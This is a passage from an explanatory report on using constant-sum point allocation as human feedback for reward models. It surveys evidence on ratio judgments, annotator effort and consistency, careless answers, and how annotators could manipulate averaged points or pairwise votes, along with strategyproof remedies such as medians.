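Psychologists have tested ratio judgments of sensations far more thoroughly than market researchers have tested ratio judgments of products. By 1955, psychologists were using constant-sum judgments to build scales for lifted weights. If one weight seems half as heavy as a second, and the second half as heavy as a third, the first should seem a quarter as heavy as the third. This loop test applies to any judgment a researcher can turn into a ratio, including a split of points.

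*A theory of relative judgment* (Fagot, 1978) applied this test to all nine published studies Fagot could find that reported enough detail. People had judged circle size, angle, brightness, velocity, darkness, area, odour strength and, in two studies, weight. They generally put the items in the right order, but in seven of the nine studies, including both on weight, their ratios failed the test with systematic errors. The odour study was one of the two that passed, but its judgments were the least consistent, so its errors may have been too scattered to show a pattern.

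When people compared two very different items directly, the ratio they reported was always more extreme than the one implied by their comparisons of each item with a third item in between. In the seven studies that failed, the direct ratio of larger to smaller was typically about a third larger than the product of the two intermediate ratios. Someone who splits A and B 60–40 and B and C 60–40 would split A and C about 75–25. The ratio reading predicts 69–31 and the difference reading predicts 70–30, so for moderate splits like these, both predictions may be off by several times the gap between them.

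Fagot's explanation is that people judge the smaller item in a pair as closer to the larger one than it really is. If every judgment brings the two items closer by the same factor, a chain of two judgments includes the factor twice and a direct judgment includes it once. This simple correction removed the systematic errors in some studies, but a looser version, in which the factor depends on the larger item in the pair, did better. Seven of the nine studies showed no systematic errors under the looser version. (Neither version can hold for nearly equal items, because the factor would make the smaller one seem larger.)

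If the factor depends only on the larger item, as in the looser version, it cancels when two items are each compared with the same larger item. Annotators could therefore see every answer beside one excellent reference answer. Suppose the vague answer about bread gets 25 points against the reference's 75, a ratio of 1 to 3, and the mostly wrong one gets 10 against 90, a ratio of 1 to 9. The vague answer is then worth three times as much as the wrong one, whatever distortion the reference introduced. This method would require the reference to be better than every other answer. Fagot's evidence also comes from brightness and weight, and it is unknown whether annotators distort the quality of text in the same way.

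### When people subtract instead

A more basic doubt is whether people who are asked for ratios judge ratios at all. Pairs can rank differently by ratio than by difference. In an example from Birnbaum (1980), the ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference is smaller (3 versus 4). So people who can judge both should sometimes rank pairs differently when asked for ratios than when asked for differences.

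Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, tested this with likeability, which is closer to the quality of a response than a weight is. They asked 23 students to compare how likeable two people would be, each described by a single adjective such as "sincere" or "clumsy". For the "ratio" task, the students gave 100 if the two people were equally likeable, 200 if the first was twice as likeable, and so on. For the "difference" task, they used a 9-point scale from liking one person very much more to liking the other very much more. The training sessions included checks that the students followed the instructions for each task.

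Students ranked the pairs in nearly the same order whether they were asked for ratios or differences. Their "ratio" answers imply values of 2.67 for sincere, 1.45 for excited, 1.40 for thrifty and 0.36 for mean. If those values measured likeableness, the difference between sincere and excited (1.22) would be larger than the difference between thrifty and mean (1.04). Most students rated the difference between thrifty and mean as larger, which matches the order of the ratios (3.9 for thrifty to mean and 1.8 for sincere to excited). The students therefore seem to have made the same comparison in both tasks and reported it in two ways.

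Torgerson suggested in 1961 that if people have only one way to compare two things, calling it a ratio or a difference is "a decision, not a discovery". Hagerty and Birnbaum tried to find out whether the students were dividing or subtracting by having them compare one pair of people with another pair. The students were able to judge the ratio of two differences, and their answers fitted that formula and none of the simple alternatives. But when they were asked to judge the difference between two ratios, their answers looked like differences between differences. A single set of values for the adjectives could account for all six tasks in the experiment, assuming the students always began by subtracting.

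A theory based on division could also reproduce the answers, but it needed two different scales for the same adjectives, so Hagerty and Birnbaum chose subtraction as the simpler theory. Their conclusion depends on assuming that a person's impression of an adjective stays the same from one task to the next.

They suggest that people subtract when a quality has no clear zero. On a map, for example, it makes no sense to ask how many times as far east Philadelphia is as Denver unless someone first decides where east begins. We can ask how many times as far Philadelphia is from San Francisco as from Denver, because distance has a natural zero. Likeableness and the quality of an answer may be more like positions on the map. Kattner and Gast are similarly cautious about liking in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, and conclude that researchers can't simply treat the numbers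 in people's direct ratings as ratios.

### What this means for training on points

Even if people subtract, whether a developer should train on differences between points depends on how people turn their impressions into numbers. Hagerty and Birnbaum found that the "difference" answers rose roughly in a straight line with the underlying difference, while the "ratio" answers rose exponentially. Taking the logarithm of an exponential response recovers the underlying difference, which is what the ratio reading of points does when it sets the gap between two scores to log(aA/aB).

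Suppose an annotator feels that A is better than B by one step and that B is better than C by one step, and turns each step into a factor of 3. The splits are 75–25 for A against B, 75–25 for B against C, and 90–10 for A against C. They pass the ratio test because 3 × 3 = 9, even though the annotator felt only differences. The logarithms of the ratios are 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2, so the distance from A to C is correctly twice as large as each step. The raw gaps in points are 50, 50 and 80, which would make it only 1.6 times as large.

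Points can be good data for the ratio loss even if "four times as good" means nothing. If the instructions ask for differences, and annotators give point gaps in proportion to the differences they perceive, the developer should train on those gaps. The loss should match the instructions, so a dataset of point allocations should include the wording that annotators saw.

It should also record the examples shown to annotators. Hagerty and Birnbaum showed their students sample ratios of up to 8 to 1, and the largest typical answer was 7.5 to 1. They didn't test whether different examples would have changed the answers, but they expected such numbers to depend on details of the experiment, such as the range of the items. An instruction sheet that shows a 95–5 split might get wider splits from the same annotators than one that stops at 80–20. The ratio loss turns wider splits into larger gaps between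 scores, which would move the language model further from its starting point.

The students' success with ratios of differences suggests that points are more likely to be real ratios when annotators divide them among improvements, such as correcting a drug dose, a date and a misspelled name, than among responses, which have no clear zero. Each improvement is itself a difference, and making no improvement is a natural zero. This is the budget across several prompts that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires, and it seems the most likely of all the ways to use constant-sum allocation to produce real ratios. The evidence is indirect because the students were judging adjectives, but a developer could check it by running the three-item test on improvements: dose against date, date against name, and dose against name.

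## Effort, consistency and careless answers

The three-item test has annotators make more splits than scoring needs, since two are enough to place three items on a scale. Extra work matters in any format because developers usually pay for annotators' time, and annotators who tire may stop thinking about their answers.

### Answers and reading time

To judge k responses to one prompt, an annotator gives k ratings or makes k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. With constant-sum allocation, the annotator gives a single answer of k numbers that must add up to a fixed total.

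| Responses | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons | Constant-sum allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 linked numbers |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 linked numbers |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 linked numbers |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 10 linked numbers |

Pairwise comparison can take less effort than judging every pair. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort them if annotators never contradict themselves. Preference datasets also often have only one pair per prompt.

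Measuring effort by the number of answers also leaves out reading time, which can be much longer than answering time. Suppose a rating or a choice takes 5 seconds and dividing points among four responses takes 40 seconds, excluding reading time.

| Task | Responses that take 5 seconds to read | Responses that take 60 seconds to read |
|---|---|---|
| Four ratings | 40 s | 260 s |
| Six pairs, one annotator who remembers the responses | 50 s | 270 s |
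| One allocation over all four | 60 s | 280 s |
| Six pairs, six annotators | 90 s | 750 s |

Allocation takes 50% longer than rating when responses are short but only 8% longer when they are long, because the annotator then spends four minutes reading with either method. Sending each pair to a different annotator is by far the slowest option, since each annotator has to read both responses from scratch, but it gives the developer six people's opinions. These estimates assume that annotators can remember the responses well enough to divide the points without rereading them. Four one-minute responses total roughly a thousand words, and an annotator who rereads them all before dividing the points needs nearly nine minutes instead of five.

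Rereading costs money when the judge is a language model that handles each request separately. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5 judge five responses to each of about 5,000 prompts. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 pairwise comparisons, asking about each pair in both orders. That is about 3 cents per prompt for the ratings and 13 cents for the comparisons.

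Formats also differ in how much can be learned from each answer. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), people answered 80 questions of a single type, and the researchers used the answers to predict which of two items each person would prefer. The best predictions were wrong 15% of the time and came from asking people to rate out of 100 how funny animal GIFs were. But a GIF takes seconds to watch, so this is weak evidence of how much can be learned from an hour of annotation when the items are long.

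### Dividing 5, 7, 9 or 11 points between two brands

Market researchers have tested whether people answer constant-sum pairs as consistently as plain choices. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013), in *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, had 122 students in the Netherlands judge five brands of bottled water. Each student first chose between the brands in all ten pairs. About three weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned each student to divide 5, 7, 9 or 11 points between the brands in each of the same pairs. The totals were odd so that nobody could split them evenly. The researchers chose water because many people don't care which brand they get, which makes contradictions more likely.

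They counted how many students gave most points to a brand they had earlier rejected, and how many had circular preferences, such as Spa over Evian, Evian over Vittel and Vittel over Spa. They also repeated the first pair at the end and measured how strongly the two answers correlated.

| Format | Students | Changed at least one winner | Winners changed, out of 10 | Had a circular preference | Correlation on the repeated pair |
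|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 122 | – | – | 11.5% | – |
| 5 points | 25 | 60% | 1.2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 7 points | 31 | 19% | 0.3 | 16% | 0.76 |
| 9 points | 33 | 15% | 0.2 | 3% | 0.85 |
| 11 points | 33 | 15% | 0.2 | 3% | 0.89 |

The result for 5 points is hard to explain, since the winner is as clear in a 3–2 split as in a 6–5 split. Those students don't seem to have been answering at random, because they were consistent on the repeated pair. No group made plain choices a second time, so the study can't show how many winners would have changed in three weeks if the format had stayed the same.

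The figures for circular preferences are weaker than they look. In the groups with 9 and 11 points, 3% is one student each, and the difference from the 11.5% for plain choices is not statistically significant. Everyone made the plain choices first, so practice could also account for some of the improvement. In an earlier study of consumers in 14 countries, which De Beuckelaer and a different team ran with 11 points per pair, 27.8% of people had at least one circular preference. The rate ranged from 10.2% in the Netherlands to 44.4% in the United Kingdom, so Dutch students may be unusually consistent. (Even the British figure is far from random. Someone who flipped a coin for all ten pairs would have an 88% chance of a circular preference.)

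De Beuckelaer and colleagues conclude that 9 points work as well as 11, that 7 are a reasonable compromise and that 5 are too few. Their measure of how intensely people expressed preferences hardly changed between 5 and 11 points. They didn't test a budget of 100 points, but their results give little reason to expect the extra precision to help much.

With only 7 points to divide between two responses, constant-sum allocation is almost the same as a graded comparison. It allows eight possible splits, none of them a tie, as does the eight-step scale in Anthropic's early research. The main difference is that the annotator sees numbers instead of labels such as "slightly better".

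### Dividing points among many items

Hauser and Shugan cited earlier warnings that people find it hard to allocate points among all the items at once and do it inaccurately. Many of Orme's survey respondents, for example, put nine countries in the wrong order. More evidence comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects their city should fund.

For *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) recruited about 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk to vote on projects such as bike lanes and library upgrades. Each person saw a list of 10 or 20 projects and used one of six voting formats. People who divided 100 points among the projects took longer to vote than those who picked up to five favourites, chose a set that fitted the city's budget or ranked the whole list.

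After voting, participants answered three questions about what they had just done. Those who had divided points did worst, even though a bonus depended on their answers. One question asked which project they had given the most points, which may be harder than recognising a project one has approved. But people who had ranked the projects were asked a similar question about their top choice, and they did best. The people who divided points still rated the task as quite easy, so developers shouldn't rely on annotators to report that they are struggling.

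The extra time may not be large. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that voting times in this experiment were similar for every format except one that ranked projects by value for money. People dividing points also had more to read, because they saw each project's cost and most of the other groups did not.

Shortening the list seems to help. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), Yang, Hausladen and colleagues had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 projects in six formats. The students found it hardest to divide 5 points among all 24 projects and easiest to tick as many projects as they liked. But in the two formats they most wanted a city to use, they first picked five projects, then ranked them in one format and divided 10 points among them in the other.

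The students ranked their five projects and then immediately divided points among them, but a third gave some project fewer points than one they had ranked below it. When the budget for all 24 projects rose from 5 points to 10, 19% of students gave at least one project fewer points than before. Some may have changed their minds as they thought about the projects, but a reward model would treat both sets of numbers as equally accurate.

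Sorting items before assigning numbers may also help. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, studied quadratic surveys, in which people spend a fixed budget of credits on votes and n votes for one option cost n² credits. Three votes cost 9 credits, for example, which discourages people from spending everything on one favourite. In a laboratory study with 41 people and either 6 or 24 options, some people used an ordinary single-page survey, while others sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. People who sorted first jumped around the list less and made about as many changes to their votes, but spent more time on each option. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra time as deeper thought, though it would also raise costs for a developer paying by the hour.

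Results from quadratic surveys may not carry over to constant-sum allocation. According to preliminary results from Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), the quadratic cost and the fixed budget are both necessary. When each vote cost the same, which is in effect constant-sum allocation, the surveys were not significantly better than ratings at revealing people's preferences.

Annotators would rarely have to divide points among 24 model responses, but dividing them among four long ones could be just as demanding. A sensible interface would have annotators rank the responses first and then divide the points. It would also flag any points that contradict the ranking, so the annotator can decide whether to change the points or the ranking.

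A developer would have to measure more than time to find out whether the extra effort is worthwhile. *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, by Chrzan and Golovashkina, compared constant sum with five other methods in a customer satisfaction survey of 1,284 people. It measured how long each method took, how well it distinguished between items and how well it predicted other answers or behaviour. Taking the same three measurements on model responses would show whether slower answers were also better.

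### Judging the same responses again

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people reach the same verdict about model responses when they rate them individually as when they compare them in pairs. They hired 26 workers on Mechanical Turk. Half rated single responses from 1 to 7, and half chose between two responses, with the option of calling them equal. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers combined the answers of three workers per format and checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the choices.

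| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie by ratings, winner by choice | 27.5% |
| Winner by ratings, tie by choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are easy to give on a seven-step scale. Still, the 40.6% agreement rate is not much better than the 33% expected by chance with the same shares of ties and wins. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response 66% of the time.

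Different people used each format, so these figures mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement, which was common. One worker's choice matched the combined choice of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called the pair equal. GPT-3.5 judged in both formats, and its verdicts still differed on 58% of pairs, although it reversed the winner in only 9%. GPT-3.5 and the model that wrote the responses are now very old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

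The inconsistent pairs tended to be close, and people seemed to look for different things when choosing between responses than when rating them separately. In one case, the people who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The people who rated them separately marked down the denser one, partly because it seemed to ignore the instructions.

The format used to evaluate models can affect which training format appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People compared the picked responses with those from a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39%. When they judged by rating, the gains were similar, at 4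 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A test of constant-sum allocation that judged the final model only by pairwise choices could therefore favour pairwise training.

None of this shows how consistently one person rates. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in PRISM and PluriHarms where the same annotator had rated identical or very similar material more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the PRISM cases and 36% of the PluriHarms cases. Part of the difference in PluriHarms was justified, because some of the prompts differed in meaning. For three pairs of harmful prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

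They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given clearly different ratings to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 involved material nobody would have a stable opinion about. For example, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, the annotator could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Only four cases looked like misreading or confusion about the task. The researchers picked all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of inconsistency is.

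It is unclear whether allocating points would produce more consistent answers. Some of the variation in ratings probably comes from people rating more generously on some days than others, and comparing responses side by side would remove that. Side-by-side comparison would not help an annotator who can't decide whether a neutral response is balanced or evasive. Dividing 100 points would make that annotator's passing preference look precise, whereas a pairwise choice would not record its strength.

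### Spotting careless answers

A developer can catch some careless annotators by looking for circular preferences, but only in pairwise data. Someone who flips a coin for each of the six pairs among four responses has a 63% chance of producing at least one cycle. Ratings and allocations over a whole set can't be circular because numbers can always be ordered, so this check can't distinguish a random allocation of 10, 40, 30 and 20 points from a careful one.

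Careless annotators are likely to split points evenly. Under the ratio loss, a careless 50–50 split has the same average effect on a reward model as a coin-flip choice, because coin flips push the scores in each direction equally often. If 10% of judgments are careless in either way, a pair that careful annotators would split 95–5 averages 90.5–9.5, and the learned gap falls from 2.9 to 2.3. For a pair they would split 60–40, the gap falls only from 0.41 to 0.36. Carelessness therefore shrinks large gaps the most, and those are the gaps developers would collect points to measure.

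Careless even splits are easier to detect than careless random choices. An annotator who answers 50–50 on most pairs stands out from others who saw the same pairs, whereas random choices in pairwise comparison look like real preferences. Giving annotators an odd number of points to allocate prevents even splits, but it also forces people who see no difference to invent one.

Rounding does less harm, except when shares are near 0 or 100. Rounding each share to the nearest 10 changes the gap between two responses by at most 10 points, which is tolerable when the gap is read as a difference. When it is read as a log ratio, a 96–4 view corresponds to a gap of 3.2. Entering 90–10 reduces the gap to 2.2, and entering 100–0 leaves it undefined because one share is zero.

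Interfaces can prevent some mistakes. De Beuckelaer and colleagues' survey rejected any answer that didn't add up to the required total, and Wellings et al. (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested displays that show voters how many points they have assigned and how many remain. But a correct total doesn't guarantee that the numbers reflect the annotator's opinion. Suppose an annotator enters 50, 30, 15 and 15 for the four bread answers and has to remove 10 points. Taking them all from the last answer changes the ratio between the first and last from 3.3 to 10. Working down the page and giving the last answer whatever is left can cause similar distortion. One solution is for the software to accept the original numbers and scale them down to about 45, 27, 14 and 14. This preserves the ratios, but annotators who know about the scaling no longer have to make trade-offs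 within a budget.

The most direct check on any format is to show annotators some of the same responses twice, in a different order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be useful. Deciding what to do with inconsistent annotators is harder. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators may have been more careful. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter like this could also remove people for having more moderate views. Repeats also can't identify annotators who misreport on purpose, since they can give the same false answer every time.

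## Whether annotators can manipulate the result

An annotator with strong political views might want a chatbot to share them, and a company's employees might want it to recommend the company's products. Such people have a reason to misreport what they think of the responses. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. How close a feedback format comes to being strategyproof depends on what annotators record and how the developer combines their answers.

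### Piling points on one response

Suppose ten people each divide 100 points among responses A, B and C, and the developer averages the results. Nine of them give an average of 30, 50 and 20. The tenth would honestly give 50, 40 and 10, and wants A to do as well as possible against B.

| The tenth person's answer | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
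| 50, 40, 10 (honest) | 32 | 49 | 19 | 17 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 8 |

The false answer cuts B's lead by more than half. Each point that the tenth person moves from B to A narrows the lead by 0.2, however many they have already moved, so they have no reason to leave B any points. Anyone who cares only about the final scores does best by putting all 100 points on the response they most want to promote, because each point helps them most there, however others answer.

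A more moderate person might want the average to match their own opinion. If their ideal were 50, 40 and 10, they would still answer 100, 0 and 0, because even that would bring A's average to only 37. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the same temptation when residents propose how to divide a city's budget. A voter who wants a 60–40 division may propose 100–0 if the first option has little support.

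If all ten people exaggerate like this, A's average is the percentage of people who like it best. The developer no longer learns how strongly anyone prefers A. The developer also doesn't learn whether A's supporters prefer B to C, which a pairwise comparison would have shown.

Manipulation can do more damage if the developer averages the logarithms of the ratios. Suppose the other nine people all gave 30, 50 and 20. An honest tenth answer leaves B ahead of A by 0.44, but an answer of 98, 1 and 1 produces a tie, because the logarithm of 98 is about as large as the logarithms of the other nine people's ratios combined. The cross-entropy loss is safer because it fits the average shares.

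Ratings have a similar weakness. An annotator who would honestly rate A 60 and B 50 can report 100 and 0, which widens the average gap among ten annotators by 9 points. Freeman and colleagues analyse a game in which voters give each option any score from 0 to 1, and the options share the budget in proportion to their total scores. Voters do best by giving 1 to every option that would otherwise get less than they want and 0 to every option that would otherwise get more. Graded comparisons limit how far an annotator can exaggerate, because the strongest answer available is "much better".

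### False votes against a rival

An annotator can't exaggerate a single pairwise vote. If there are only two responses, voting for the one they like less helps it win. With three or more, an annotator can hurt a rival to their favorite by voting against it when it appears beside a weaker response.

This works because standard training ranks responses by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, this ranking is the same as the one produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each candidate a voter ranks below it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training follows the Borda count even when developers intend to take no position on how to combine people's preferences.

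In the earlier bread example, answer A is concise, B is long, C is vague and D is mostly wrong. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. Each annotator judges all six pairs.

| Annotators' behaviour | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Wins for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| One supporter of B ranks A last | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyone ranks their favourite's main rival last | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

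In the second row, one annotator makes B the winner by claiming that the vague answer and the false one are both better than A. Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, but B still comes first. The third row shows how this can backfire: when both sides do it, the vague answer wins, although everyone thinks A and B are better. This kind of lie takes more knowledge than piling up points, because the annotator has to know which response is the main rival. The annotator also has to hope that the other side stays honest. When each annotator sees only one pair, the lie is hard to carry out on a single prompt, so an annotator would have to vote against a type of response, such as concise answers, across many prompts.

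*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to pairwise data. It proves that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if annotators never make mistakes, a fixed list of features captures their preferences, and the trained model faces the same mix of pairs as the annotators did. The two results differ because they assume the scores are used differently. In the newer paper, the model chooses between two responses at a time, roughly in proportion to the votes, so a false vote only makes the annotator's less preferred response more likely. The Borda trick works when training searches for the highest-scoring of many responses, because voting for D over A lowers A's score and so helps B. Reinforcement learning is closer to this second case, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting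 model is weak.

Simple votes resist exaggeration because they don't record how strong each preference is, but leaving that out can lead to worse choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that in effect lets a randomly chosen person decide. It is strategyproof, but in the worst case it achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible benefit. The worst cases resemble the Pell Grant example. The loss was limited when they applied the rule to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where such lopsided conflicts were not typical. Cardinal feedback still faces a dilemma, because if strong preferences count for more, people have a reason to claim them.

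### What one dishonest annotator can cost

Annotators can still exaggerate through pairwise votes when a method infers each person's tastes from many votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two qualities, which we call detail and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. One annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. If both answer honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75.

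Now the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, by choosing the colder of any two equally detailed responses. A now seems worth nothing to this annotator, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The annotator never states a number, but gets 0.75 from B instead of 0.5 from A.

This lie defeats Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of annotators' average reward. A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single dishonest annotator can make Pessimistic Social Welfare choose a response that is almost worthless to everyone. In their example, the annotator claims a strong taste for a quality that nobody cares about. The example is extreme because the invented taste is as strong as all the other annotators' real tastes combined. A developer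 could prevent this particular example by limiting how strong any one person's preferences can appear.

Any method that fully prevents manipulation gives poor results in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. For example, ten annotators might each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice is the best compromise. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, implies that a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can select at least three different options must always follow one particular annotator's preferences. That annotator's favourite has an average value of about 0.1. Using chance doesn't improve the worst case.

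The proposed remedy, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is not quite strategyproof. It uses each annotator's choices to estimate how much weight they give each quality, then takes the median weight across annotators. Suppose five annotators' weights for warmth are −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the last annotator answers as if their weight were 10, the average jumps from 0.14 to 1.94, but the median stays at 0.2. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the model with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians.

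Annotators can still gain slightly from lying, because the method only estimates their weights. The limit on that gain halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee requires that the model can vary each quality independently, which isn't true in the example with detail and warmth, where getting more detail means losing warmth. (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which presents another training method, also settles for a limit on how much people can gain from misreporting.)

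The remedy reduces accuracy even if every annotator is honest. The guaranteed upper limit on estimation error grows with the number of annotators, even when they all have the same tastes. Ten annotators with identical tastes would each need about 100 times as many comparisons as a single annotator to get the same guarantee. The actual loss of accuracy could be smaller, but the analysis is theoretical and includes no test on human annotators.

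A second drawback is that the method uses the median when the goal is the best average. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound, this difference disappears when there are many annotators, but that can't be right for skewed preferences. In the Pell Grant example, the information produces an average gain of 1.2 units but a median loss of 1, however many users there are, so a median rule would leave it out, just as a majority vote would.

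### Taking the median of budgets

Taking the median also protects point allocations from manipulation. If several annotators split 100 points between two responses and A's median is 45, an annotator who wants A to have 60 gains nothing by reporting 100, because 60 is already above the median.

With three or more responses, the separate medians may not add up to 100. Freeman and colleagues solve this by adding imaginary answers, called phantoms, to each response's list. The phantoms start at zero and rise together until the medians have the right total. In one version, three annotators need four evenly spaced phantoms, as in this example from the paper, converted to points:

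| Answer | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Second annotator | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Third annotator | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary median | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Median with phantoms at 0, 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

If the third annotator changes 90, 0 and 10 to 100, 0 and 0, the last row stays the same, whereas A's average would have risen from 47 to 50. In the earlier example with ten people, if the first nine all gave 30, 50 and 20, the result is 30, 50 and 20 whatever the tenth gives, so even an honest tenth annotator has no influence.

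Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under any rule of this type, as long as each person judges a result by adding up how many points each option is from their ideal. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the guarantee fails for a broader class of preferences, in which people still have one ideal division but may measure distance from it differently. An annotator who cares only whether A beats B doesn't meet the condition either.

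Developers would also have to choose between versions. If 100 people want to give everything to A and 99 want to give everything to B, the version that minimises total dissatisfaction gives A everything, despite the near-even split. The evenly spaced version divides the budget almost equally, but it sometimes picks a result even though another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Freeman and colleagues proved that no rule of this type can avoid both problems. They left open whether other truthful rules exist, and *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) later constructed some.

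A bigger practical problem is that a median needs several people to judge the same responses, which preference datasets rarely provide. A developer could get some of the benefit by training the reward model on absolute error instead of squared error:

loss = |rA − rB − k × (aA − aB)|

This loss pulls the model's prediction towards the median of the answers to similar pairs. If the model currently predicts a 60–40 split, answers of 70–30 and 100–0 push it equally hard in the same direction, so an annotator who believes 70–30 gains nothing immediately by answering 100–0. The loss would therefore reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but it wouldn't guarantee honesty, because Freeman and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a reward model that generalises from one pair to another.

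### Making strong votes expensive

The quadratic surveys that Cheng and colleagues tested, in which n votes cost n² credits, offer another defence against piling everything on one option. Suppose an annotator can vote for two improvements, correcting a date and correcting a misspelled name. Each vote for the date is worth s₁ to the annotator, and each vote for the name is worth s₂. Having bought v votes for an improvement, the annotator pays about 2v credits per vote for a small further amount. The best plan spends the budget so that the last credit buys the same value on both improvements:

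s₁ / (2v₁) = s₂ / (2v₂), so v₁ / v₂ = s₁ / s₂

The votes are in the same ratio as the stakes. If the date has a stake of 4 and the name a stake of 3, a budget of 100 credits buys 8 votes for the date and 6 for the name, since 8² + 6² = 100. In ordinary constant-sum allocation, each vote costs one credit, so a credit spent on the date always buys more value than one spent on the name, and all 100 would go to the date.

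The derivation assumes that every vote moves the result by the same amount and that people act alone. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but two people who buy five votes each spend only 50 in total, so people can gain an advantage by coordinating or using fake accounts. A fixed budget also shows only how much someone cares about one correction relative to another. Someone who barely cares about either would still spend all 100 credits.

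Real people may not calculate like this. Most managers in Hauser and Shugan's study divided points in a pattern that fitted either differences or ratios, so they can't have been giving everything to the winner of each pair. But they had little to gain by lying in a survey about telecommunications devices, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who want to steer a chatbot. In a preliminary finding from Crowd Dynamics Lab, quadratic surveys lost their advantage over ratings when every vote used the same number of credits. That is consistent with the derivation, although exaggeration may not be the reason.

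### Committed users and paid annotators

Users with a stake in how the model behaves are the most likely to exaggerate, and a developer who collects feedback inside a product usually knows little about them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts such unvetted users with the contracted professionals assumed in most research on annotators' incentives, and proposes filtering and weighting users' judgments by quality. For this kind of open feedback, pairwise votes or medians are safer than averaged points.

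Paid annotators may never use the model they help to train, so if they earn a fixed amount per judgment, they gain more from working quickly than from steering the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy and ideology as reasons annotators' answers may be unreliable. It also mentions older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward truthful answers when nobody can check them against a correct answer.

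*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can detect low effort and pay annotators for careful work. It assumes that an annotator judges some fraction of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The usual check, counting how often the annotator agrees with an expert on some of the pairs, works badly when reasonable people disagree. If careful annotators and experts would each choose A over B 70% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert on only 58% of such pairs, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

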